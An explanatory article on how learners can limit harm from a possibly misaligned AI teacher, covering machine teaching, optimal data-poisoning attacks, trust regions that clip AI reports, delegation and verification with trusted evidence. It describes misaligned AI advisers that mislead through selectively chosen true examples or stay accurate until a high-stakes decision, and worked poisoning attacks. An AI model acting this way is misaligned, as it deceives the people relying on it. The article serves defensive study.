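# Learning from a teacher that may be misaligned: loss functions and trust

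## A learner, a teacher and a loss function

Learning from a possibly misaligned teacher is a problem in machine learning and AI safety in which a learner depends on a teacher that knows more than it does but may be pursuing some aim other than the learner's success. Either party can be a person or a machine. Work on the problem draws on machine teaching (the mathematics of choosing examples for a learner), computer security and research on how people teach.

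A trainee nurse has to learn when to refer patients to a specialist. Each patient has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a referral does more good than harm when the score is above a certain threshold. The trainee doesn't know the threshold, but an AI system built on millions of past records has it, and teaches her by showing her old cases with the right decision for each. If the system serves the patients, she learns quickly. But if the company selling it earns a fee on every referral and has tuned the lessons to increase referrals, she may learn a threshold that is too low without any single lesson looking wrong to her.

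In this case, the AI system is the *teacher*, which provides the examples, labels, explanations or suggestions that the *learner* relies on. Some authors call the teacher an adviser, a mentor or a sender. A learner can be a student or a user. Teaching changes a *student*, who later acts without the teacher. A *user* keeps her own judgement and decides case by case what to do with a suggestion. The trainee is a student while she takes the course, and becomes a user if she keeps using the system on the ward.

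A *loss function* assigns a number to how bad an outcome is for the learner, and lower is better. The simplest one for the trainee is the share of patients she would misjudge. A more careful one might assign ten points for a sick patient sent home and one point for a needless referral. She has trouble computing either, because she would have to know the right decisions to count her mistakes, and the teacher is the one who knows them. She has no set of test questions with trusted answers, as an ordinary machine-learning project does, unless she gets one from somewhere other than the teacher.

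Teachers can raise the learner's loss through ignorance or through misalignment. An ignorant teacher tries to lower the loss but has false beliefs about how to do it. A *misaligned* teacher makes choices that serve another aim, and it may know the subject perfectly. This distinction matters because a misaligned teacher can choose the errors that best serve its aim, whereas an ignorant teacher doesn't choose its errors for their effect on the learner. An *unreliable* teacher is one that is often wrong, for whatever reason.

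Teachers can also fail in a third way, by organising the material differently from their students. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had machines teach 480 people to sort items on a grid by showing them one labelled example per class. They modelled ignorance as an error rate, the share of the teacher's labels that were wrong, and separately varied how closely the teacher's arrangement of the items matched the student's. A teacher with no errors and a match of 0.3 produced about the same results as a teacher with 40% errors and a match of 0.8. They call a poor match "misalignment", but it is a failure to communicate, and even a well-intentioned teacher can have this problem. Participants had no indication of how reliable the teacher was, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they have reason to doubt the teacher.

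*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) sorts teaching problems by whether the teacher and the learner are each a human or a machine. People teach machines when experts pick or write documents to train a text classifier, or when people label a system's outputs as good or bad. Machines teach people through tutoring programs, and Sucholutsky and colleagues note that many users of systems like ChatGPT use them to learn new subjects. Machines also teach other machines through distillation, in which developers routinely train cheaper models to imitate a larger one's outputs. Qureshi, in notes to a podcast interview, points out that removing a misaligned teacher's visibly bad outputs may not make distillation safe, because a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

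### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine learning starts from a dataset and finds a model. Machine teaching runs the other way: Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines it as the problem of finding the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. The general statement that Zhu and colleagues give is short:

> Choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ = MachineLearning(D).

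D is the dataset the teacher shows, and θ is the model the learner gets by running its own algorithm on D. The teaching cost can be the number of examples or the effort a human student puts into absorbing them. The weight η sets how much this cost matters to the teacher relative to the teaching risk. In the most common version, the teaching risk is the squared distance between θ and the teacher's target model. The teacher can influence θ only by choosing D, so the learner's algorithm appears as a constraint, and the teacher has to know something about it.

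Zhu and colleagues define the teaching risk as a measure of how dissatisfied the *teacher* is with the result, and this need not be the learner's loss. Zhu's earlier paper, *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013), balanced the teacher's effort against the learner's future loss, so the teacher was aligned by construction. The later formula is more general and lets us define alignment. A teacher is aligned when its teaching risk rises and falls with the learner's loss, and misaligned when it can lower its teaching risk while the learner's loss goes up.

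With a harmful target, the formula describes an attack. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the victim's own algorithm produces a model that suits the attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, write the attacker's problem as minimising R(θ) + E(D, D₀), again with θ fixed by the learner's algorithm. R is the attacker's risk, for instance the distance between the learned model and the one the attacker wants. E is the attacker's effort, the size of the changes that turn the original data D₀ into D, which a careful attacker keeps small to escape notice. Mei and Zhu describe a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker". The attacker's problem differs from the teacher's only in its target and in measuring changes to the data instead of counting examples.

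Mei and Zhu tried this on three standard learning methods. Using quality ratings for 1,600 wines, they altered the measured features until a classifier used alcohol as the main sign of a good wine. The optimal attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a cruder method. Using 4,601 emails, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit", which had been informative. This took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's counts to zero.

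Their third case is a climate record, the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the record falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend with as little effort as possible. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker tilts the whole record slightly, which few people would notice. Their formula, with the rounded slope, gives a change of no more than about five days in any year. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes a single year by roughly 170 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

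These attacks assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely. Mei and Zhu call this a strong assumption and treat it as a starting point. It may matter less when the teacher keeps interacting with the learner. Zhu and colleagues describe how a teacher with partial knowledge can alternate lessons with probes, asking the student to predict a new case and using the answer to better estimate how the student learns. A manipulative teacher would probe its student just as a good tutor does. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021), which presents an algorithm for helpful teaching, acknowledges that changing the teacher's objective would turn it into a poisoning algorithm.

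### How true examples can mislead

Mei and Zhu's attacker falsifies records, but a misaligned teacher often doesn't need to, as the trainee's referral level shows. Zhu and colleagues open their overview with the same kind of task, in which a learner looks for a threshold between 0 and 1 and inputs are spread evenly over the interval. To get within 0.001 of the true threshold, the learner needs about a thousand random labelled examples. If it picks its own questions, it needs about ten, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval and discard half each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

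Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, so patients at or above 0.5 need a referral ("positive") and the rest do not ("negative"). The trainee sees one positive and one negative example and puts her threshold midway between them. Her loss is the share of patients she misclassifies, which equals the distance between her threshold and 0.5.

| Teacher | Shown as negative | Shown as positive | Learned threshold | Patients misjudged |
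|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Misaligned, wants more referrals | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 19% |
| Misaligned, wants fewer referrals | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 19% |
| Ignorant, believes the threshold is 0.60 | 0.59 (false) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Lying, wants more referrals | 0.00 | 0.02 (false) | 0.01 | 49% |

The teacher who wants more referrals shows the trainee a patient at 0.10 who did not need one and a patient at 0.52 who did. Both labels are correct, but the trainee sets her cutoff at 0.31 and unnecessarily refers everyone between 0.31 and 0.50, which is 19% of all patients. The teacher misled her with true statements by choosing which ones she saw. The ignorant teacher told her something false but did about half as much damage, so a learner who grades teachers by the truth of each statement would wrongly rank the ignorant teacher as more harmful.

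Truthfulness restrains the teacher somewhat. With correct labels, the lowest threshold a teacher can induce is 0.25, from examples at 0 and 0.5, and the highest is just under 0.75, so the error is at most 25%. A teacher that can attach any label can push the error close to 50%.

The choice of loss function matters too. The two misaligned teachers each cause errors on 19% of patients, but the one who wants more referrals causes only needless referrals, while the other sends sick people home. If the loss is 10 for a missed patient and 1 for a needless referral, the average loss per patient is 0.19 with the first teacher and 1.9 with the second.

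A learner who trusts the labels but not the selection of examples has some protection. The true threshold must lie between her two examples, so a threshold at the midpoint can be off by at most half the gap. This bound is 0.01 after the helpful lesson and 0.21 after the lesson with 0.10 and 0.52, so in the second case she should ask for another example. She could also pick the questions herself, but she would need about ten where a helpful teacher would have needed two. Neither measure helps against false labels. The ignorant teacher's examples are as close together as the helpful teacher's, so they give the same bound of 0.01, which is too small by a factor of ten.

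As Zhu and colleagues observe, the typical learning algorithm assumes that its data are a random sample, not that someone selected them. A learner that knows a teacher chose its examples can benefit from this, provided the teacher means well. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a learner that judges each candidate model by how well it explains the example's label and by how likely a helpful teacher would have been to pick that example from the ones available if the model were true. They proved that under mild assumptions this learner improves faster than one that uses the label alone. But a learner that assumes a misaligned teacher is helpful will treat the teacher's choice of examples as evidence about the true model, when the teacher is using that choice to mislead it.

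A teacher that gives false labels is not necessarily a bad teacher, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Suppose the truth is y = 2x, and the learner fits a line through the origin by ridge regression, a method that shrinks its estimate of the slope towards zero. With the shrinkage weight set to 1, the learner infers a slope of 1 from the correct point x = 1, y = 2, but infers the correct slope of 2 from the false point x = 1, y = 4. Human teachers also depart from the strict truth when they simplify for beginners, though Zhu and colleagues remark that in education a teacher free to mislabel may raise ethical questions. Whether a teacher is aligned depends on the effect it aims to have on the learner, and the truth of its individual statements is imperfect evidence of that aim.

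### Students and users

The trainee's threshold is a teacher-student case. After teaching ends, the learner relies on whatever model it has acquired, and the loss is the expected penalty for its errors on everything it meets afterwards. In a teacher-user case, the teacher continues to make suggestions. The user weighs a suggestion against her own view before each decision, and her loss is the sum of the penalties for her actions.

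The harm a bad teacher can do depends on whether it trains a student or advises a user. One misleading lesson affects every later decision the student makes on that subject, but the lesson is often a fixed set of examples, which somebody can inspect before the student acts. A user can reject any single suggestion, but the teacher sees each case as it comes up and can wait for an important one before giving misleading advice.

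Suppose a user faces 100 decisions. She loses 1 point for a mistake on any of the first 99 and 1,000 points for a mistake on the last. On her own she errs a fifth of the time, so her expected loss is about 220 points. If she always follows an ignorant adviser that is wrong 1% of the time regardless of the stakes, her expected loss falls to about 11. A misaligned adviser gives good advice on the first 99 decisions and bad advice on the last, so it is also right 99% of the time, but following it loses her 1,000 points. She could not have told from past accuracy which adviser she had, because the misaligned adviser's record was perfect until the last decision.

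*An Overview of Machine Teaching* makes a similar distinction in security research, between attacks on a finished model, where someone alters a single input such as the image of a stop sign so that the model misreads it, and attacks on the training set, which cause the model itself to learn the error. One person can be exposed to both kinds of harm. A nurse who follows a system's suggestions for a year is also learning from it, so her own judgement, which was supposed to be the safeguard, may have moved towards the system's.

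Researchers have proposed four ways for a learner to keep its loss low when its teacher may be misaligned. The first is to limit the teacher's influence, so that a suggestion changes a decision only as much as the learner's probability that the teacher is aligned (the *alignment probability*) can justify. The second is to check what the teacher says against *trusted evidence*, meaning labels, observations or tests that the learner obtains independently of the teacher. The third is to require that the user understand the advice, and to credit the teacher only for what the user can afterwards do or judge on her own. The fourth is to rely on the learner to generalise past the teacher's faults. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, for example, a capable model trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms that teacher.

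## Limiting how far a doubtful teacher can move a decision

A user can limit the harm from bad advice without finding out whether her teacher is aligned. She needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how far the advice may move her decision. A good rule limits the damage a misaligned teacher can do and still lets an aligned one help. Economists have studied advice from people with a stake in the decision for decades, and most of the exact results come from their models.

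### A teacher with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a teacher whose aims differ from the user's. In the version that later work uses most, the right action is a number t, such as the right dose of a drug, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The teacher knows t and the user doesn't. She picks a dose a, and her loss is (a − t)². The teacher earns a little more when patients take a little more, so its loss is (a − t − b)², where b is its bias, which she knows. What the teacher tells her affects its loss only through the dose she picks, and she has no way to check it.

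Exact reports can't last. If the user believed every figure, the teacher would report t + b. If she then subtracted b from every figure, the teacher would add another b. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, the teacher in effect reveals only which of several intervals t lies in. Coarse messages can last because a teacher that wants to exaggerate has to claim the next interval up, which may push the dose higher than even the teacher would like.

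The lengths of the intervals follow from a short calculation. A user who knows only the interval picks its midpoint. When t sits exactly on the cut point between two intervals, the teacher must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred dose, t + b, lies halfway between them. Writing this out gives a simple rule:

> length of an interval = length of the interval below it + 4b

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below. Three intervals fit, with lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are near 0.133 and 0.467. Four don't fit, because the extra lengths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) add up to more than 1. The user's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or about 0.016. With no advice she would choose 0.5, and her expected loss would be 0.083. The advice is most precise about low doses, which a teacher with this bias has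 least reason to claim falsely.

Two intervals of length w and w + 4b must add up to 1, which is possible only if b is below 1/4. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the user can learn nothing from the teacher's message. The teacher is still far from hostile at that point, since its preferred dose is higher for patients who need more, but the user can't separate that from its general preference for higher doses.

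The teacher loses from this too. Its expected loss is the user's loss plus b², about 0.018, whereas it would be 0.0025 if the teacher told the truth and she believed it. The user can reduce her own loss by committing in advance to how she will respond. If she promises to give whatever dose the teacher recommends, it recommends t + b and she loses b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses as a sceptical listener. If she promises to follow any recommendation up to 0.95 and to give 0.95 otherwise, she loses slightly less, about 0.0023. Even at b = 0.25, where the teacher's recommendations would otherwise convey nothing, promising to follow them reduces her loss from 0.083 to 0.0625.

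Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, mention a general result of this kind, in which a user does strictly better by committing to an arbitrator that decides based on the teacher's messages. Their own finding is that both parties can be better off when some messages are lost and replaced by random ones. In the model above, a small enough amount of this noise can help at almost every level of bias. They use an example from the economist Roger Myerson, in which a sender dispatches a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives half the time. If it arrives, the receiver knows the situation. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether the sender kept it at home or it got lost. This uncertainty makes honest communication possible where a reliable messenger would have carried nothing useful.

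These results depend on the user knowing the teacher's bias, b. If she promises to follow a teacher whose bias she estimates at 0.05 and it is actually 0.5, her loss is 0.25, three times what it would be with no advice. The cap at 0.95 made little difference when her estimate was right, but here it reduces her loss to about 0.15.

### A teacher that is truthful with a known probability

An AI system rarely comes with a known bias in a known direction. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume instead that the user knows only the alignment probability, which they write as α. With probability α the teacher truthfully reports its belief, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the world. Otherwise it may report anything. The user has some information of her own and looks for the rule that does the following:

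> The learner chooses the decision that maximises α × (expected payoff if the teacher is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff across all the ways the teacher could report).

A payoff is the reverse of a loss, so higher is better. The second term treats a misaligned teacher as if it were trying to hurt the user. The user plans for this because she can't rule out any particular behaviour, though Dworczak and Smolin don't predict that misaligned AI systems will behave this way.

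They prove that every optimal rule amounts to a *trust region*, a connected set of reports that the user accepts unchanged. She combines a report inside the region with her own information by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If a report falls outside, she clips it, which means replacing it with the closest report inside the region and treating that one as the teacher's. The distance from a report to a substitute, called a Bregman distance, is the payoff she would lose by acting on the substitute if the original report were true.

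Dworczak and Smolin give the example of a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests. An AI system reads the x-ray and reports a probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor forms her own probability from an interview. The prior probability of sickness is one half, and each of their probabilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The trust region then has an exact formula. If α is one half or less, the doctor ignores the AI. At α = 0.75 she takes reports between 0.36 and 0.64 at face value, and at α = 0.9 those between 0.24 and 0.76. At α = 0.99 she still clips reports above 0.92 to 0.92 and those below 0.08 to 0.08.

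Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports 0.95, and the doctor's own probability is 0.30. If she uses the report as it is, the two combine to 0.89 and she orders the tests. If she clips the report to 0.64, they combine to 0.43 and she doesn't. Under this clipping rule, she won't order the tests when her own probability is below 0.36, however high the AI's report is. The table shows how often she would misjudge a patient under three rules.

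| Doctor's rule | AI is truthful | AI does its worst | Average at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Take every report at face value | 16.7% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Clip reports to between 0.36 and 0.64 | 19.8% | 33.9% | 23.3% |

If she could only trust the AI fully or ignore it, trusting it would be worthwhile only if its probability of being aligned were above 86%. With clipping, the AI is of some use once α exceeds 50%. But the guaranteed gain is small. At α = 0.75, her average error falls by less than two percentage points. She also loses about three eighths of the benefit of a truthful AI, because the confident reports she clips are the most informative.

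Dworczak and Smolin derive the boundary of the region from a game between the user and the misaligned teacher, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove a minimax theorem that holds when the possible reports and the user's possible private signals are finite in number, and for yes-or-no questions like the doctor's they construct the solution directly. In equilibrium, only a truthful AI sends reports inside the region, so the doctor can safely believe them. A misaligned AI sends extreme reports that point the wrong way. At α = 0.75, about 68% of the reports above 0.64 come from a truthful AI, and 82% of the patients in those reports are sick. The other 32% come from a misaligned AI, and only a quarter of those patients are sick. Overall, 64% of the patients with reports above 0.64 are sick, which is the figure the doctor was going to use.

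The user therefore gets the same guarantee as if she had known the misaligned teacher's strategy in advance. She also has no reason to abandon the rule once a report arrives, because following it is what she would think best anyway. By contrast, she would be tempted to break the promise to follow a biased teacher's doses as soon as she heard the recommendation and could work out the true dose from it.

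The optimal region depends on the stakes. If a correct decision matters more for sick patients than for healthy ones, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor accepts higher reports of sickness than before and becomes more sceptical of reassuring ones.

Clipping works here because the doctor has information of her own, so a different report from the AI can change some of her decisions and not others. For a user with two options and no information of her own, the optimal rule is to trust every report or none, except in borderline cases. Suppose that referring the patients who need it brings an average benefit of G over all patients, and that referring the others does average harm of L. Following a truthful teacher yields G, and following a hostile one yields −L. Without the teacher, the user gets G − L by referring everyone, or 0 by referring no one. If G is 3 and L is 1, she can get 2 on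 her own. Following the teacher guarantees 3α − (1 − α), which is more than 2 only if α is above 0.75. In general, α has to exceed max(G, L)/(G + L), which is never less than one half.

The required alignment probability can be much lower when there are many possible answers. Suppose there are N equally likely illnesses, the user gets a payoff of 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise, and the teacher knows the answer and is aligned, and so truthful, with probability α. Her expected payoff is at least α if she always follows the teacher and 1/N if she ignores it and guesses, so the advice helps whenever α exceeds 1/N. With 20 illnesses and an alignment probability of 30%, following the teacher makes her right at least 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

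A lying teacher has to make a truthful teacher's reports worthless, and this gets harder as the number of possible answers grows. On a yes-or-no question, a teacher that lies as often as it tells the truth gives no information. With 20 possible answers, "influenza" from a teacher that is truthful 30% of the time still makes influenza far more likely than it was. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the alignment probability above which advice has some guaranteed value lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible answers, and that where it falls in this range depends on what the teacher knows. Their result applies to any user who benefits from every bit of information.

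This argument counts all wrong answers as equally bad, but in medicine some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that one of the 20 treatments loses 100 points when given to a patient with a different illness. If α is one half, a user who follows every recommendation can expect to lose about 47 points per patient in the worst case, because the misaligned teacher will recommend that treatment to every patient who has a different illness. If she refuses that treatment and follows every other recommendation, she keeps most of the value of the advice, with a guaranteed expected score of 0.475 per patient, compared with 0.05 from guessing.

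### Choosing what the teacher sees

The user can also limit a teacher's influence before it gives any advice, by controlling which facts it sees. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a user who decides which attributes of her patients to show an AI. She knows from past records that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. She scores 1 for each patient she treats if the treatment works, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 for each patient she doesn't treat. Without more information, she treats nobody and scores 0.

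Now she lets the AI see an attribute that 40% of patients have and 60% lack, without knowing whether it has anything to do with the treatment. The AI reports what fraction of each group needs treatment, and she treats a group if the reported fraction is at least half. At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the AI tells her so, and she averages +0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two thirds of the other group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate in her records. She treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and averages −0.6.

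Her records rule out some lies, and she can use this by choosing a smaller group. Suppose the attribute picks out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get her to treat the rest, just over 80%, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would put the overall figure above 40%, and she would notice. The small group is therefore the only one it can persuade her to treat, and it can raise or lower her score by about 0.2. If the group is slightly larger than 20%, the AI can again lie about the rest without her noticing. The worst case then drops to −0.4, because she treats four fifths of the patients and three quarters of those don't need it.

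Fudenberg and Liang call the three sensible choices the trust, hedge and distrust points.

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the alignment probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute of 40% of patients (trust) | +0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |
| An attribute of just under 20% (hedge) | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Nothing (distrust) | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |

The last column weights the best case by the probability that the AI is aligned and the worst case by the probability that it isn't. The worst case is very pessimistic because it assumes that the AI is hostile and that the hidden facts are the ones that let it do the most damage.

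Showing the AI only a rare attribute is a good way to limit its influence because the size of the group caps the number of patients it can affect. If 30% of patients need treatment and the user will accept wrongly treating 10% of patients, she can disclose one attribute that picks out a tenth of patients, or several rarer ones that together cover no more than that. The AI can't get her to treat the remaining 90%, since that would imply that at least 45% of all patients need treatment. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the hedge point disappears, and each extra point of possible gain adds exactly one point of possible loss.

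Fudenberg and Liang work out in which patient groups a hospital should first withdraw trust from an AI. In one of their examples, 65% of one group need treatment and 52% of another. The hospital should start hedging in the first group once the probability that the AI is aligned falls below about 88%, but wait until about 52% in the second. The second group is almost evenly split, so the only safe attribute picks out just 4% of it, and hedging would leave the AI able to do hardly any good there. Once the probability falls below one half, the hospital stops using the AI in every group at once.

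The user does even better if she can also limit how much an attribute could reveal. Where at most a third of patients need treatment, the best attributes for a moderately doubtful user could prove that someone needs treatment but could never prove that someone doesn't. If 30% of patients need treatment and the AI has a one-half probability of being aligned, a user without such limits gains nothing from the AI. With them, she can show it an attribute that picks out 16% of patients, chosen so that at least 16% of the patients in any group are sure to need treatment. Her best case is then +0.16 and her worst about −0.11, so the AI is worth consulting. However, she has to know these limits on the evidence before seeing any of it.

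*Robust Trust* and *Friend or Foe* differ on whether the user should share what she knows. Dworczak and Smolin's doctor should never tell the AI her own findings, because she knows how good the AI's information is and can combine it with her findings herself. Fudenberg and Liang's user doesn't know how the attributes bear on the treatment, so she has to show the AI something to learn anything from it. In both papers, the user holds back information that a hostile AI could use against her.

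### Handing over the decision

Delegating a decision to a teacher puts no limit on the teacher's influence over it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational for a user to delegate if she is unsure of both the teacher's beliefs and its aims. They distinguish between being willing to delegate every possible decision and being willing to delegate the decisions she is likely to face.

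Dorst and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner whose teacher shares her aims should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if she *totally trusts* the teacher. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the teacher expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. Suppose she thinks rain and sun are equally likely, and she knows a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance on days when it will rain and a 10% chance on days when it won't. If she makes an even bet of one point on her own judgment, she expects to gain nothing, but the forecaster would always bet the right way and win her the point.

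Being well informed isn't enough to earn total trust. Suppose it rains on only 90% of the days when a forecaster reports a 99% chance of rain. If a woman lets the forecaster bet for her on those days, the forecaster would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and she would lose 5 cents on average. She should make that decision herself, even though the forecaster knows far more about the weather than she does.

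Herrmann and colleagues prove that when the teacher's aims may differ from hers, she should hand over every decision only if, on learning exactly what the teacher believes and wants, she would find that it shares all her firm preferences between options. This is close to requiring perfect alignment, because a single disagreement is enough to produce some decision that she shouldn't have handed over. The theorem assumes a rich range of possible options and a teacher that is certain of its own beliefs and aims. Even a small misalignment matters. The drug seller with a bias of 0.05 is an excellent judge of doses, but given a choice between the right dose and one that was 0.05 higher, it would always choose the higher one.

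Handing over one kind of decision can still be sensible, as it was with the doses. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a teacher may also have options that the user doesn't, which they call the teacher's *reach*. In their example, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents. Their average values are +2, 0 and −1.67, so she opens the first two and leaves the third. Bob thinks exactly as she does and wants the same things, but he can also open two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice expects 0.67 per box on her own and 1.9 if Bob acts for her. She could pay him a fee of one point per box, which gives him an interest opposed to hers, and still expect more than she would on her own.

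If the worst Bob could do with his greater reach is better for Alice than the best she could do with her own options, she should let him act even if he is trying to harm her. The opposite case seems at least as relevant to AI systems. Herrmann and colleagues note that a more capable system may be able to manipulate its user in sophisticated ways, or may set off high-stakes situations that the user would never otherwise have faced. Its options then include outcomes far worse than any Alice could cause alone, so she could have reason to keep the decision herself, even if she would trust the teacher with her own options.

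### How much the user has to know

Under these rules, the user doesn't need to know whether her teacher is aligned, but she still has to know how likely it is. Suppose the doctor believes that α is 0.9 and clips reports to between 0.24 and 0.76. If α is really 0.6, she can misjudge about 28% of patients on average, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Clipping to this range is only worthwhile if α is above about 0.73. It does limit the harm from her mistake, since even a fully hostile AI causes errors in 45% of cases under this rule, against 75% if she believes every report. None of the models includes a method for estimating α, and for a new AI system there is no population of similar systems with known aims from which she could estimate it.

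Averaging over α also hides a risk that matters more when many people use the same system. The 23.3% error rate in the doctor's table is an average over two possibilities. The rate is at most 19.8% if the system is aligned, and could be as high as 33.9% if it isn't. One doctor may reasonably accept that gamble. But if 10,000 doctors use copies of one system, their error rates won't average out, because the system is aligned for all of them or for none. A health service that could tolerate the average but not the bad outcome should choose a narrower region than the one that maximises its expected payoff.

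The doctor also has to know how often a truthful AI would report each probability. At α = 0.75 she clips at 0.64 because a truthful AI in that example is equally likely to arrive at any probability. If a truthful AI always knew the answer, it would report only 0 or 1, and she should replace a report of 1 with 0.75. Even with the right α, she would set the boundary in the wrong place if she misjudged how good the AI's information was, and that is hard to judge when the AI knows more than she does.

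Dworczak and Smolin also assume that, given the patient's true condition, the doctor's information is independent of the AI's. A nurse whose judgement has moved towards a system's after a year of following it may no longer have independent information. If she clips the system's report and then adds her own opinion, she is counting the system twice. The clipping limits only the report, so the system can still influence the decision through her opinion.

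*Robust Trust* and *Friend or Foe* also deal with a single decision. In a long relationship, the user would revise α as she went along, and a misaligned teacher could behave well until an important case came up. How a teacher can earn trust over repeated dealings, and whether it should, is a separate problem. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in an extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat repeated delegation as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler tries several slot machines and gradually settles on the one that pays best. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm learned the right choice between acting and delegating. They point out that this works because the teacher follows a fixed policy, so delegation has a steady average reward. A teacher that behaves well only until an important case comes up does not meet that condition.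 They recommend trial and error only where the stakes are low or the decision can be repeated.

Finally, the user has to be able to compute the rule and stick to it. For yes-or-no questions, the region is an interval, and a spreadsheet can find its ends. With more possible states, the region can take complicated shapes, and Dworczak and Smolin note that many standard algorithms are poorly suited to finding it. People may also struggle to apply even a simple rule under pressure. Dworczak and Smolin cite a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions from an AI system made even experienced radiologists less accurate. They therefore want an organisation to write the rule down before it starts using the system. The software can then automatically clip extreme outputs, or send them for a second reading or further tests, without relying on each doctor to be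 sceptical at the right moment.

A second reading or a further test brings in information that the teacher didn't supply. Fudenberg and Liang's user relies on such information from the start. When she shows the AI an attribute of just under 20% of patients, it can't persuade her to treat the rest, because she knows that only 40% of all patients need treatment. If the AI had supplied that figure too, it could have chosen a number that fit its lie. All of these models assume that the user can't directly verify a message, so they don't cover a teacher that attaches a proof she could check. The less she can find out independently, the less influence she can safely allow. If she has no independent information on a yes-or-no question, the teacher's advice is useful to her only if she thinks the teacher is more likely aligned than not.

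## Checking what is taught with a small amount of trusted evidence

A learner who can find out even a few things for herself can use a teacher she doesn't trust. The teacher does the hard work and she checks the result, which is worthwhile whenever checking takes less effort than learning the subject alone. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, and the check doesn't require trusting whoever solved it.

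Suppose the trainee nurse's AI system gives her a finished rule for referrals, which may be far more complicated than a single threshold, and she wants to misjudge fewer than 10% of patients. She tests the rule on 44 past patients picked at random from the hospital's own files, which record who turned out to need a specialist. A rule that errs on 10% of patients or more has less than a 1% chance of getting all 44 right, and a perfect rule always does. She doesn't need an alignment probability for this calculation, but she has to make sure that the teacher commits to its rule before it can find out which patients she will use.

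### The cost of learning alone

*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is a standard way to work out how many examples a learner needs. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which is right, and receives random labelled examples of the kind that will come up later. The learner's final rule is "approximately correct" if its loss, the share of new cases it gets wrong, is at most ε. "Probably" means that the learner only has to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

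Richer classes of rules take more examples to learn. The usual measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. A single threshold has d = 1, because it can label any one patient either way but can't refer the lower-scoring of two patients without also referring the other. If a hospital needs a separate threshold for each of 10,000 diagnoses, d is 10,000. A learner on her own then needs on the order of d/ε examples, which is about 100,000 for a loss of 10%, up to a constant factor. The check still takes 44. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) observe in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that the gap between learning and checking has no upper limit when a perfect rule exists, because the number of examples needed for the check doesn't depend on d.

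### How many false examples a learner can tolerate

The trainee's test works because she trusts the hospital's files. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner who can't separate trusted examples from the rest. Each example she receives is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise an adversary supplies whatever it likes, knowing the right rule and everything about the learner's method. This is a worst-case form of data poisoning. For almost any class of rules, they proved, a learner can reach a loss of ε only if

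> η < ε / (1 + ε).

For a loss of 10%, the adversary's share must be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

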